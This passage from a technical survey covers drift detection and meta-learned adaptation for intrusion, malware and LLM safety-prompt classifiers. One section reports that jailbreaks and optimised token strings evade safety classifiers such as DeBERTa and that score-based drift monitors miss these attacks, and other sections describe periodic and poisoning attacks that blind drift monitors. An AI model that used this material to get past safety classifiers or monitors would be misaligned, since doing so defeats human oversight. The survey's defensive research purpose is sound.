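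*Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) uses real measurements of how neural activity responds to stimulation. Pretraining on many sessions gave a large improvement over a single-session model. MAML, with the same architecture and data, improved on pretraining at every size of calibration set (the counterpart of a support set). Its inner loop adapted a short vector describing the session. These results are evidence for both shared features and practice in adapting them, and the two explanations can both be true.

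Large language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) relates this closely to meta-learning, and the examples in the prompt do correspond to the support set. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* states that in-context learning has replaced gradient-based meta-learning as the main way such models adapt quickly. Work on gradient-based meta-learning continues at smaller scale. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) alternates first-order MAML with ordinary next-word prediction in models of 11 to 570 million parameters. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) keeps a pretrained language model fixed and runs the inner and outer loops only on small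 matrices added to it.

For a detector built on a large pretrained model, MAML therefore has to beat examples in the prompt and a new classifier on frozen features. Intrusion and malware detectors often use small networks trained on flow records or file features, with no comparable pretraining, so MAML has more room to help there. MAML also avoids the extra computation of in-context learning, which includes the support examples in the prompt for every input the detector screens and must process them again each time unless the system can store and reuse the computation.

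## Recognising that the inputs have changed

Few-shot adaptation starts from a support set drawn from the new distribution, so the change in distribution has to be detected first. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until correct labels arrive, which can take days or weeks. Adapting continuously would remove the need to choose when to adapt, but it uses up scarce labels when nothing has changed. Adapting at the wrong moment can also do harm, because a support set that mixes old and new inputs may produce a detector that suits neither.

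Researchers usually call a program that checks for changes in a detector's inputs a drift detector. Calling it a "drift monitor", or just a "monitor", avoids confusion with the detector whose inputs it checks.

### Comparing two windows

Most monitors compare a window of recent data with an earlier reference window. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) describes four stages: selecting the data, summarising it if necessary, measuring how much the windows differ, and deciding whether the difference is large enough to raise an alarm.

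Some monitors compare error rates, which are what the operator cares about, but they need a steady supply of correct labels. Others compare the inputs, or the scores the detector gives them, and need no labels. These can miss real drift, as with the 3 a.m. login, because the inputs and scores can stay the same while the correct label changes.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a simple way to compare scores. Let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share for the recent window. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

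$$D = \max_x \big|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|$$

Suppose ten reference prompts scored 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.30, and ten recent ones scored 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. At $x = 0.10$, nine of the reference scores lie at or below $x$ but only three of the recent ones do. This is the largest gap at any $x$, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is $D = 0.6$. For two windows of $n$ scores each, $D$ exceeds roughly $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ by chance in 5% of tests. That limit is 0.61 for ten scores and 0.19 for a hundred, so a gap of 0.6 just misses significance with ten scores per window but would far exceed the limit with a hundred.

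A window of 100 is likely to miss a change that affects only a tenth of the traffic, because the underlying gap can't exceed 0.10, well below the formula's limit of 0.19. A window of 1,000 lowers the limit to 0.06 but takes ten times as long to fill.

A monitor repeats the test after every new input, so a 5% error rate per test is far too high. Leong therefore simulated 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the largest $D$ in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

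### A monitor for safety classifiers

Leong applied this test to four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful requests. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models that he fine-tuned for the job, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are much larger language models. He tested five kinds of shift, which were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), harmful requests inside long harmless text, jailbreaks from public collections, and prompts with a string of tokens that an algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. Testing every classifier on every shift, with two window sizes and 20 random seeds, made 800 configurations.

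A detection counted only if the alarm came after the change and a parallel stream without a change set off no alarm. The monitor met that standard in 694 of 800 configurations (86.8%). All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the parallel stream. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for DeBERTa on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on Singlish, which suggests that each classifier needs its own settings.

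These figures somewhat overstate how well the monitor works. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the monitor would have raised an alarm even if the classifier had worked perfectly. The test measures a change in scores, much of it due to label shift, and provides little evidence about whether accuracy has fallen. The long-text condition provides even weaker evidence, because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part in two thirds of cases.

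Successful attacks were harder to detect. Leong tested 22 prompts whose optimised strings had made DeBERTa score them as safe. Most of their scores looked just like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier can help. In a separate test, checking for unusually large disagreement between DeBERTa and Llama Guard caught 37 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa had scored as safe after an attack.

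False alarms depended heavily on the traffic used to set the threshold. When harmless prompts came from a mixture of chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample of that mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. The rate may be higher on live traffic, because Leong first removed prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing. A higher threshold also makes small real shifts harder to detect.

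Leong also tested a way to respond to an alarm without new labels. The method gives each prompt a set of plausible labels, meant to include the true label 90% of the time, and abstains unless the set holds exactly one label. To correct for a shift, it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new prompts. This reweighting did very little at first for three of the four classifiers, because their embeddings had so many dimensions that a simple model could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so no old example counted as similar. Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets that included the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard on the public jailbreaks, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

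### Learning to recognise drift

A KS alarm doesn't show what kind of change has occurred. *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents Meta-ADD, a method that aims to learn from examples how to identify the kind of change. It divides a detector's record of errors into short windows and calculates the change in error rate from each window to the next. Error rates of 5%, 5%, 20% and 20% give differences of 0, 15 and 0 percentage points, which suggests sudden drift. Rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% give differences of 5, 5 and 5, which suggests incremental drift.

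A prototypical network then learns one prototype for each type of drift (sudden, gradual and incremental) and one for no drift. Yu and colleagues trained it on 5,000 simulated streams of 2,000 items, with five support streams and 15 query streams per type in each episode. On the remaining 3,000 streams, the share it identified correctly ranged from 91.3% for incremental drift to 98.5% for sudden drift. In use, a person names the type of drift when the network's classification is uncertain, and the network is updated with the answer.

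They compared Meta-ADD with seven hand-designed monitors, each paired with the same simple classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on five real streams.

| Stream | Best of seven monitors | Meta-ADD without human answers | Full Meta-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Weather | 73.7% | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Spam | 93.4% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
| Flight delays | 62.8% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
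| Poker hands | 54.5% | 55.7% | 56.1% |

Meta-ADD came first in every test, but more than half of its lead on electricity and weather came from the human answers, which its rivals did not receive. Such answers are hard to supply on real streams, where nobody knows the true type of drift. With the window settings used in this comparison, Meta-ADD had also identified the drift type correctly less than 74% of the time in simulation, against 94.6% with the best settings. It is therefore doubtful that the improved accuracy came from recognising the drift type.

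Meta-ADD does not seem to have displaced the older rules. Gower-Winter and colleagues included two hand-designed monitors, ADWIN and DDM, in a 2026 comparison because of their popularity. PUDD (2025), a later method that shares two authors with Meta-ADD, looks for drift in a model's uncertainty about its predictions.

The same two authors contributed to *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a method for a related problem. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags inputs that belong to none of the classes a model knows, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit reader. If the familiar inputs drift, for example because the camera tilts, the detector may start to flag them as well.

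The network has a feature extractor followed by a small adapter and a classifier. Each inner task is one step of a gradual shift, such as a few more degrees of rotation. The inner loop trains the adapter and classifier on the original labelled images, with an extra loss term that pulls the outputs for new, unlabelled images towards those for the old ones. It also generates artificial unfamiliar examples at the edges of the known classes and trains the classifier to reject them. The outer loop improves the feature extractor over a sequence of ten such steps. After deployment, the extractor stays fixed, while the adapter and classifier adapt to 100 unlabelled images at each step.

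In one test, the method was trained on digits rotated by up to 60° and tested on digits rotated by 120° to 174°. Its average AUROC for spotting unfamiliar images was 0.977, barely above the 0.975 of Gram, an older method that did not adapt. The method was better than Gram at identifying the digits, but its accuracy was still only 35.6%, compared with Gram's 25.6%.

The benefit was clearer on small photographs with fog, frost and other corruptions that were absent from meta-training. The meta-trained detector reached an AUROC of 0.706. The best competing method, LogitNorm, reached 0.664 when its classifier adapted without meta-training and 0.591 when it did not adapt. Plain adaptation may therefore account for more of the improvement than meta-learning does. Neither result was good enough for practical use. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar photographs, the meta-trained detector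 also accepted about 86% of the unfamiliar ones.

### Whether the choice of window creates the drift

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed, because the drift a monitor reports depends on how the data are divided. In their example, the average of a variable rises steadily from 0 to about 10. Splitting the record in the middle gives two windows whose averages differ by about 5, half the true difference between start and finish. Splitting it near the end gives a window that describes the latest data well, but the reference window then combines all the earlier data. Results from Meta-ADD show the same dependence on real data. On the electricity stream, with 50 windows per sample, Meta-ADD reported 158 drifts when each window held 1 item and 28 when each held 25.

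Real streams rarely come with a record of when drift occurred, so nobody can say which of those numbers is closer to the truth. Researchers, including Yu and colleagues, often cite better accuracy as evidence instead. Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that a monitor with frequent alarms also causes frequent retraining, which tends to improve accuracy whether or not the alarms are right.

On 11 real or partly real streams, an adaptive random forest, which uses internal drift monitors to replace outdated trees, had the best median rank when it could learn from each item as it arrived. When it had to learn in batches, on the same schedule as two ordinary forests that retrained at regular intervals, one or the other of the ordinary forests was the most accurate on every stream. The one that kept all past data won on eight streams, so forgetting older data after a drift was often a mistake.

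This is strong evidence against using a monitor only to decide when to retrain, provided that labels are plentiful. The ordinary forests received the label of every item, often in batches of 50, but a security firm that has to verify each label by hand can't work that way. For such a firm, an alarm can still indicate when it is worth labelling new items. Adaptation itself clearly mattered, since on one stream a forest trained only on the first 100 items scored 14.2%, while regular retraining reached 81.3%. Gower-Winter and colleagues still see value in monitors, but want them to show where and how the data changed.

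### Drift that a monitor cannot find

An attacker could also exploit the use of fixed-length windows. Suppose a monitor compares the last 24 hours of traffic with the 24 hours before. An attacker who sends the same malicious traffic between 2 and 3 every morning changes the traffic sharply twice a night, but every 24-hour window contains the same mixture. The monitor might detect the pattern when it first begins, but after that even a perfect statistical test would find no difference between the windows.

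Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that this is a general property. Let the data at time $t$ be a mixture of two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_t = f(t)\,P + \big(1-f(t)\big)\,Q$$

A monitor with two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$ misses the drift whenever $f$ repeats with period $l$. For a monitor with a fixed reference window to miss it, $f$ must also have the same average after the reference period as during it. This holds for any measure of difference between the windows. Some measures also miss other changes. For example, a KS test on each feature separately misses a change in how the features are correlated.

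In simulations with 1,000-item streams and windows of 100, a permutation test found no significant change in such periodic streams. Lengthening a fixed reference window from 100 items to 150 exposed the same pattern. The obvious defence is to run several monitors with different windows, since a stream would then have to go undetected by all of them. Monitors that test for any change within a single window avoid this weakness. An attacker would also have to know the window length, and Hinder and colleagues suspect that their constructions are numerically unstable.

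Water companies look for leaks in pressure data, which follow a weekly pattern. With one-day windows, a monitor mostly detected weekends. With one-week windows, the weekly pattern no longer triggered it, and it mainly detected the leak.

An attacker who can insert data has other options, such as provoking a false alarm in a quiet period, as *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against drift monitors.

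### Detectors that adapt before the alarm

A detector that keeps learning can remove the evidence its monitor needs. Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, using monitors that add up errors over time. One of these, CUSUM, computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - p_0 - \delta)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, $p_0$ is the normal error rate and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. If the error rate jumps by 0.33 and $\delta$ is 0.01, each item adds 0.32 on average, and a threshold of 25 takes about 78 items to reach. A detector that recovers within 60 items stops the sum at about 19, after which it drains away.

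Larger changes can be harder to detect because the model adapts to them faster. With a threshold of 25 and an adaptive random forest, the monitor detected none of the jumps below 0.11, 92% of those near 0.33 and 4% of those of 0.50. On simulated financial data, a method closely related to CUSUM detected 932 of 1,080 drifts when monitoring a single non-adaptive tree, but none when monitoring the adaptive forest. Routine updates to existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the lost signal, so preventing the forest from replacing trees only partly solved the problem.

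Monitors that compare windows largely avoid this problem. ADWIN caught 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the adaptive forest. However, these monitors are less reliable when the detector already makes some errors, and KSWIN then raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand items. Using a forest without internal drift monitors restored 913 detections for the cumulative monitor, but the forest's accuracy was about 24 points lower after a severe shift. A frozen copy of the detector, used only for monitoring, would in principle avoid that loss. Minato and colleagues also show how to calibrate the threshold, and a value of about 22 works for jumps between 0.20 and 0.40. For jumps below 0.12, no threshold could catch the drift within their limit on false alarms.

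A missed alarm still matters after accuracy has recovered if the operator needs to know that an attack took place, or if the detector recovered by learning from data an attacker supplied. Minato and colleagues tested only tree-based models. A meta-trained network that adapts continuously might make missed alarms more likely, since it is trained to recover within a few steps.

### Choosing what to label

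Labelling the inputs that set off an alarm can mean labelling many that the classifier already gets right. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (Azizi, Okui and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier that identifies 21 types of internet-connected device, such as cameras and smart speakers, from network flows. The test covers 3.38 million flows over two years. A monitor flags a flow if any of its features has a value that was rare for the predicted device. It caught 77% of misclassified flows but also flagged about half of the correctly classified ones.

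Retraining every week on only the flagged flows gave an average F1 of 0.917. Retraining on random flows, in the same proportion as the monitor flagged each week, gave 0.965, close to the result of labelling everything. The comparison is uneven because the random strategy labelled 10.15% of all flows and the flagged strategy only 2.66%. That gap arose partly because the flagged flows came from only some of the new behaviour, and a monitor updated on them alone flagged fewer and fewer flows while other changes went unlabelled. In one week the F1 for a Google smart speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446, and a week later, after retraining on the flagged flows, it was 0.389.

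Random selection also did better when both methods used the same number of labels, though by a much smaller margin. With labels for 0.1% of flows, it reached an F1 of 0.897, compared with 0.885 for selecting the flows about which the classifier was least confident. Azizi and colleagues conclude that a drift signal is better for deciding how many flows to label than which ones. When they used the signal to set the number of labels each week and picked the flows at random, F1 was 0.893 with 17% fewer labels. They did not compare this with a constant weekly rate using the same total number of labels, so the benefit of varying the rate remains uncertain.

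The choice of flows also affects how well a meta-trained detector can adapt. If its training episodes drew support sets at random from each task, a support set containing only flagged inputs would be unlike any it was trained on. A random sample of recent inputs is closer to that training, but when attacks are rare, the sample may contain too few to fill the positive half of the support set.

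## Adapting intrusion and malware detectors

An intrusion detector that learns only what normal traffic looks like needs no attack examples in its support set. This kind of anomaly detector scores each input by how far it departs from the normal pattern. Engineers can train it on unlabelled records as long as few of them are attacks, and after the traffic changes, they need only some recent unlabelled records to adapt it. The method assumes that attacks look unusual, which isn't always true.

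### How REACT adapts without labels

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *REACT*, combined anomaly detection with meta-learning. Each task holds the unlabelled records of one month or one network service. The detector's weights are the sum of two parts:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{meta}} + \theta_{\text{adapt}}$$

All tasks share $\theta_{\text{meta}}$, while $\theta_{\text{adapt}}$ is a small correction, or residual, for one task. A hypernetwork $h$ proposes the correction from the support set $S_i$ and some context $c_i$:

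$$\theta_{\text{adapt}}^i = h(S_i, c_i)$$

The hypernetwork encodes each support record, averages the results and adds an encoding of the context, which is what the operator knows about the task besides its records. When each task is a month, the context is the month's position in time. When each task is a service, Zhang and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to describe the service's normal and anomalous behaviour, then turned the description into a list of numbers. The detector for a newly installed service can then start with weights similar to those used for an older service that resembles it.

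Training alternates between updating the shared weights $\theta_{\text{meta}}$ and updating the hypernetwork. With the hypernetwork fixed, REACT generates a correction for each sampled task, refines it by gradient descent on the support set, and uses the query loss to update $\theta_{\text{meta}}$. It then samples other tasks, fixes $\theta_{\text{meta}}$, and uses the query loss of the unrefined corrections to update the hypernetwork. This second loss includes a penalty, $\lambda\lVert\theta_{\text{adapt}}\rVert^2$, on large corrections. Without it, the split between shared weights and corrections would be arbitrary, because adding any amount to $\theta_{\text{meta}}$ and subtracting it from every correction leaves the detector unchanged. The penalty moves whatever the tasks have in common into the shared weights.

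REACT needs 10 to 100 unlabelled records to adapt after deployment. The hypernetwork generates a correction in under 2 milliseconds, and one to ten rounds of fine-tuning then adjust it in another 19 to 255 milliseconds. The shared weights do not change. Zhang and colleagues also prove that the alternating training converges for linear models, but the proof requires the input features in each task to be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is hardly ever true of real traffic.

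### REACT against simpler ways of adapting

The REACT experiments used three datasets, each with a different underlying anomaly detector. AnoShift contains traffic records from a university network between 2006 and 2015. Its detector was an autoencoder, which compresses each record and tries to reconstruct it; a poor reconstruction counts as suspicious. The second dataset contains program files from 2010 to 2014. Its detector was DeepSVDD, which measures how far a file's embedding lies from a central point. The third, NSL-KDD, is a revised version of intrusion data from a 1999 competition. Half of its services were used as training tasks and half as test tasks. Its detector was GOAD, which learns to recognise artificial alterations of normal records.

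Support sets had 100 records for AnoShift and ten for the other datasets, and about 10% of the test records were attacks. Two of the competing methods also use meta-learning. OC-MAML (one-class MAML) learns its starting weights from single-class support sets. After deployment, ACR only recalculates the averages the network uses to rescale its inputs, without taking gradient steps. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

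| Method | AnoShift | Malware files | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 0.711 | 0.517 | 0.742 |
| Training from scratch on the support set | 0.740 | 0.366 | 0.738 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.704 | 0.568 | 0.818 |
| ACR | 0.763 | 0.580 | 0.751 |
| OC-MAML | 0.777 | 0.678 | 0.855 |
| REACT | 0.823 | 0.725 | 0.867 |
| Training from scratch on all of the task's data | 0.768 | 0.601 | 0.931 |

REACT beat the static model by 14.9 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning gained 4.0 points and OC-MAML 11.3, so most of the improvement came from a kind of meta-learning that predates REACT. On AnoShift, fine-tuning did slightly worse than leaving the detector unchanged, and a new autoencoder trained on only 100 records did better than both, so the old weights were evidently a poor starting point.

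For malware detection, training from scratch on ten files gave an AUROC of 0.366, much worse than random scores, and isolation forest, a standard static anomaly detector, reached only 0.266. Reversing isolation forest's scores, so that the most ordinary files count as the most suspicious, would give an AUROC of 0.734, slightly above REACT's 0.725. This isn't a fair comparison, because an engineer would need some labelled files to know that the scores should be reversed. But it suggests that malware in this collection looked more typical than harmless software, which is the opposite of what the approach assumes.

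In the AnoShift comparison, the training data cover 2006 to 2010 and the test data cover 2006 to 2015, so part of the average score comes from years included in training. The choice of base detector matters about as much as adaptation. A static DeepSVDD scored 0.772 on AnoShift, almost the same as the autoencoder with OC-MAML. On NSL-KDD, REACT's lead over OC-MAML is only 0.013 and was measured on six test services.

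AUROC also makes the detectors look more usable than they are. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold moves, was 0.438 for REACT on AnoShift, 0.275 on malware files and 0.556 on NSL-KDD. Random scoring would give about 0.10. Precision would be even lower on a network where attacks make up less than a tenth of the records. Zhang and colleagues don't report false-positive rates at a fixed threshold or explain how to choose that threshold after the detector adapts.

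### What the gain depends on

Without the context, REACT's AUROCs were 0.787, 0.677 and 0.850 in the table's order, close to OC-MAML's 0.777, 0.678 and 0.855. Nearly all of REACT's lead over OC-MAML therefore depends on the context, and a hypernetwork that receives only the support records adds little. Part of the context's benefit may not come from its content, because replacing it with random numbers also gave slightly higher scores than removing it. On NSL-KDD, using GPT-4's descriptions gave an AUROC less than 0.01 higher than using random numbers.

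Given the month as context, REACT's hypernetwork produced similar weights for neighbouring months, which suits gradual drift. But every future month falls outside the training period, and the date carries no information about abrupt changes such as a software migration last week. For these, REACT has to rely on the support records.

Without the penalty on large corrections, AUROC on AnoShift fell to 0.654, below the static model. With the penalty, AUROC was 0.728 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.823 at $\lambda = 10$ and 0.789 at $\lambda = 100$. Finding the best value by comparing AUROCs requires labelled attacks, so a method that adapts without labels may still need some during setup. Fine-tuning after deployment mattered most on NSL-KDD, where AUROC dropped to 0.728 without it.

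Attacks among the supposedly normal records are another difficulty. If one record in ten is an attack, a random support set of ten contains at least one attack about 65% of the time, and the detector may learn to treat it as normal. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of attacks in the training data from 1% to 20%. These are the AUROCs on AnoShift:

| Method | 1% attacks | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
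| Training from scratch on the support set | 0.818 | 0.791 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.812 | 0.765 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| OC-MAML | 0.827 | 0.803 | 0.777 | 0.755 |
| REACT | 0.832 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.775 |

When only 1% of the records were attacks, REACT was 0.020 ahead of fine-tuning and 0.014 ahead of a network trained from scratch on 100 records. At 20%, it led fine-tuning by 0.170. On this network, REACT's main advantage seems to be that it tolerates attacks in its unlabelled data. If an operator can keep the support set nearly clean, much simpler methods do almost as well. On the malware files, however, REACT led fine-tuning by about 0.14 or more at every level.

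A detector that needs no labels may not have to adapt on so few records, since a busy network produces 100 flows very quickly. On NSL-KDD, training from scratch on all the data from each new service reached 0.931, well above REACT's 0.867. Both figures benefited from labels, because GOAD trains only on harmless records and Zhang and colleagues removed the attacks from its training data. On the other two collections, training on all the data did worse than REACT, probably because the detectors also learned to treat attacks as normal. The case for adapting on a handful of unlabelled records is strongest when a service has only just started, or in the first minutes after an abrupt change.

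### New malware families

An anomaly score doesn't identify the threat. Analysts also want to know which family a malicious file belongs to, and a classifier trained on known families has no output for a new one. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, deal with this by adding prototypes. Their encoder turns 1,830 static features of a Windows program into an embedding of 32 numbers. It learns from triplets, which consist of a file $a$, another file $p$ from the same family, and a file $n$ from a different family. The loss for a triplet is

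$$\max\{0,\; D(a,p) - D(a,n) + \alpha\}$$

where $D$ is the squared distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the file from the other family is farther away than the file from the same family by at least the margin $\alpha$. A second loss term rewards embeddings from which a decoder can reconstruct the original features.

A clustering algorithm then divides each known family into one or more dense groups. If a new file lies too far from all of them, FARM puts it in a buffer. Once ten files in the buffer form a dense group, their average embedding becomes a new prototype. The prototype takes an existing family's label if the files are an altered version of that family, and becomes a new class if they belong to a new family. FARM retrains the encoder once it has collected 100 files from the new family.

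FARM classifies by prototypes, but it doesn't meta-train its encoder on support and query sets. Its results are therefore evidence for the value of good reusable features, but they don't show whether meta-training would improve performance further.

Guldemir and colleagues trained the encoder on early samples of eight families and tested it on later samples of the same families. New prototypes raised the average F1 from 0.90 to 0.95. Most of the benefit went to families that had changed a lot, such as Upatre, where F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.86. Three families had hardly changed and needed no adaptation.

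They then introduced eight unseen families, one at a time. FARM recognised 84% of their files as unfamiliar, and prototypes built from ten files gave an average F1 of 0.85. Precision was 0.98 but recall was only 0.77, so files assigned to a new family nearly always belonged to it, but many of that family's files were assigned elsewhere. The problem was harder with several new families at once. With ten examples of each, accuracy was 87.5% for three new families and 76.8% for eight.

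The Vobfus family shows why prototypes sometimes fail. FARM flagged only 20% of Vobfus files as unfamiliar. Vobfus often installs malware from the families Fareit and Zbot, which were both in the training data, and the encoder placed all three close together. In an encoder trained without Fareit and Zbot, Vobfus formed a separate cluster. The overlap therefore came from the encoder, and new prototypes couldn't correct it. Retraining the encoder on the accumulated Vobfus files raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.99. Across all eight families, retraining raised average F1 from 0.85 to 0.94, although Virut did not improve.

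These experiments include no harmless software, a serious gap for anyone who wants to use FARM as a detector. New harmless programs are unfamiliar too, and ten similar installers could form a cluster as easily as ten ransomware samples. The tests also leave out packed files, although packing is common in real malware.

### Attacks that the detector has never seen

FARM can't label a new family until it has ten examples. Roy, Mili and Boker (2026), in *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*, aim to detect a new class of attack from its first appearance. Their method does all its meta-learning before deployment, in episodes that use different combinations of known attacks. It doesn't adapt after deployment, so it is a form of domain generalisation.

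In the inner stage of each episode, an encoder and a classifier train on normal traffic alone, with the aim of calling all of it normal. A network could achieve this by calling every possible input normal, so the inner stage can't produce a detector by itself. The outer stage freezes the encoder and adjusts the classifier on normal traffic plus 5 to 50 examples from each of several attack classes. Besides the usual classification loss, it adds a penalty when the average confidence that normal traffic is normal doesn't exceed the same average for attacks by a margin $m$:

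$$\max\{0,\; m - (\bar{s}_{\text{normal}} - \bar{s}_{\text{attack}})\}$$

The next episode uses another combination, in the hope that a boundary which has to work for many kinds of attack will also work for kinds it was never trained on.

Roy and colleagues kept five attack classes out of training altogether. Their method had the highest AUROC on each of them:

| Held-out attack | Roy and colleagues | Best of five other methods |
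|---|---|---|
| Flooding with the HOIC tool | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| Infiltration | 0.830 | 0.757 |
| Mirai, a botnet | 0.958 | 0.947 |
| Spoofing | 0.891 | 0.773 |
| Web attacks | 0.945 | 0.883 |

Other methods often did as well or better on attack classes in the training data, so the benefit is mainly for new attacks, as intended. Roy and colleagues stopped training at a point where the detector did well on both the known and the held-out classes. If they used the test results to choose that point, the held-out attacks were not fully held out. They also didn't compare the changing episodes with one ordinary training run on the same attack examples, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from meta-learning.

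Their F1 scores contain errors. For the HOIC attack, they report a precision of 0.862, a recall of 0.990 and an F1 of 0.990, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.92. For infiltration, they report an F1 of 0.735, which is too low, since the precision and recall give 0.83. AUROC doesn't depend on these figures, so it is the safer basis for comparison.

The test sets were half normal traffic and half attacks, and this even split makes a high false alarm rate harder to see. The precision of 0.718 and recall of 0.983 for infiltration imply that the detector flagged about 39% of normal traffic. If 1% of traffic were attacks, precision would fall to 2.5%, or 39 false alarms for every attack detected. The detector might help rank traffic for further screening, but it would raise too many alerts to investigate them all.

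### New weights for every input

REACT produces one correction per month or service, while DyMETER can produce one for each input. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) developed DyMETER from their earlier method, METER, in *Catching Every Ripple*. DyMETER trains an autoencoder on the first fifth of a data stream. A small controller then estimates how familiar each new input is. The autoencoder scores familiar inputs with its weights unchanged. For an unfamiliar input, a hypernetwork uses the input to generate a shift in those weights, and the adjusted autoencoder scores that input.

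The controller estimates an amount of evidence for each of the two labels, because a probability alone can't distinguish scarce evidence from conflicting evidence. Evidence of 2 and 2 gives a probability of 50%, as does evidence of 200 and 200. In the first case the controller has processed hardly any similar inputs, while in the second it has processed many with mixed labels. DyMETER adapts only when evidence is scarce, as in the first case.

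DyMETER has no tasks, support sets or query sets, so it is meta-learning only in the loose sense that one network, the hypernetwork, learns to set the weights of another. When Zhu and colleagues gave the hypernetwork random numbers instead of the input, AUROC on supercomputer log messages fell from 0.906 to 0.816.

On security data, DyMETER improved only slightly on older methods. It scored 0.991 on NSL-KDD, against 0.988 for the best competitor, and 0.990 on the original 1999 competition data, against 0.987. Its NSL-KDD score isn't directly comparable with REACT's 0.867, because REACT's test included services that were absent from its training data. NSL-KDD is also a strange test for a method that assumes attacks are rare, since about 47% of the records in the version used were attacks.

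The way DyMETER uses uncertainty may cause trouble with real attackers. If $R$ is the reconstruction error, $U$ the uncertainty and $r$ a reference error, the anomaly score is

$$A = R\,\exp\big(\lambda U (r - R)\big)$$

For an uncertain input, the exponential factor lowers the score if the error is above the reference and raises it if the error is below. This avoids false alarms when harmless traffic changes, but it may also lower the score of a new attack, which can be uncertain and hard to reconstruct too. With the published value $\lambda = 0.6$, an uncertainty of 0.5 and a reference error of 1, an error of 2 gives a score of 1.48, and an error of 10 gives only 0.67. A very strange input can therefore score lower than a mildly strange one, though whether errors this far above the reference occur in practice depends on how the data are scaled.

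DyMETER can also retrain its modules in the background when uncertainty builds up. To test whether this is worth the extra computation, Zhu and colleagues divided a stream of sensor readings from flying insects into five parts. One version trained on the first part and then relied only on its hypernetwork, while the other also trained on each later part. Average AUROC was 0.795 without the extra training and 0.796 with it. The training helped slightly on the second and third parts and hurt slightly on the fourth and fifth. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with too much freedom also learns to reconstruct anomalies. But each part contained only about 100 anomalies, so differences of 0.02 or less may be due to chance, and results from insect sensors are weak evidence about intrusion detection. In this one test, the updates required more computation and brought no average benefit,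 whereas retraining brought a large benefit in FARM.

### Spending labels well, or inventing them

Other work trains the detector in a largely conventional way and concentrates on how to get labels. More than 300,000 new malicious Android programs appear each month, and an analyst can examine about 80 a day, so one analyst working every day would cover less than 1% of them. In active learning, the detector selects which files the analyst should label. In pseudo-labelling, the detector trains on its own confident predictions as if they were labels.

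*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) does both. It represents each Android program as a list of zeros and ones, where each digit records whether the program has some feature, such as permission to send text messages. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled program, flipping about 1% of the features in one copy and 5% in the other. If the detector is at least 95% confident about the first copy, its prediction becomes the label for the second. If a program contains both a familiar sign of malware and a new one, and the flips remove the familiar sign from the second copy, the detector has to learn from the new one.

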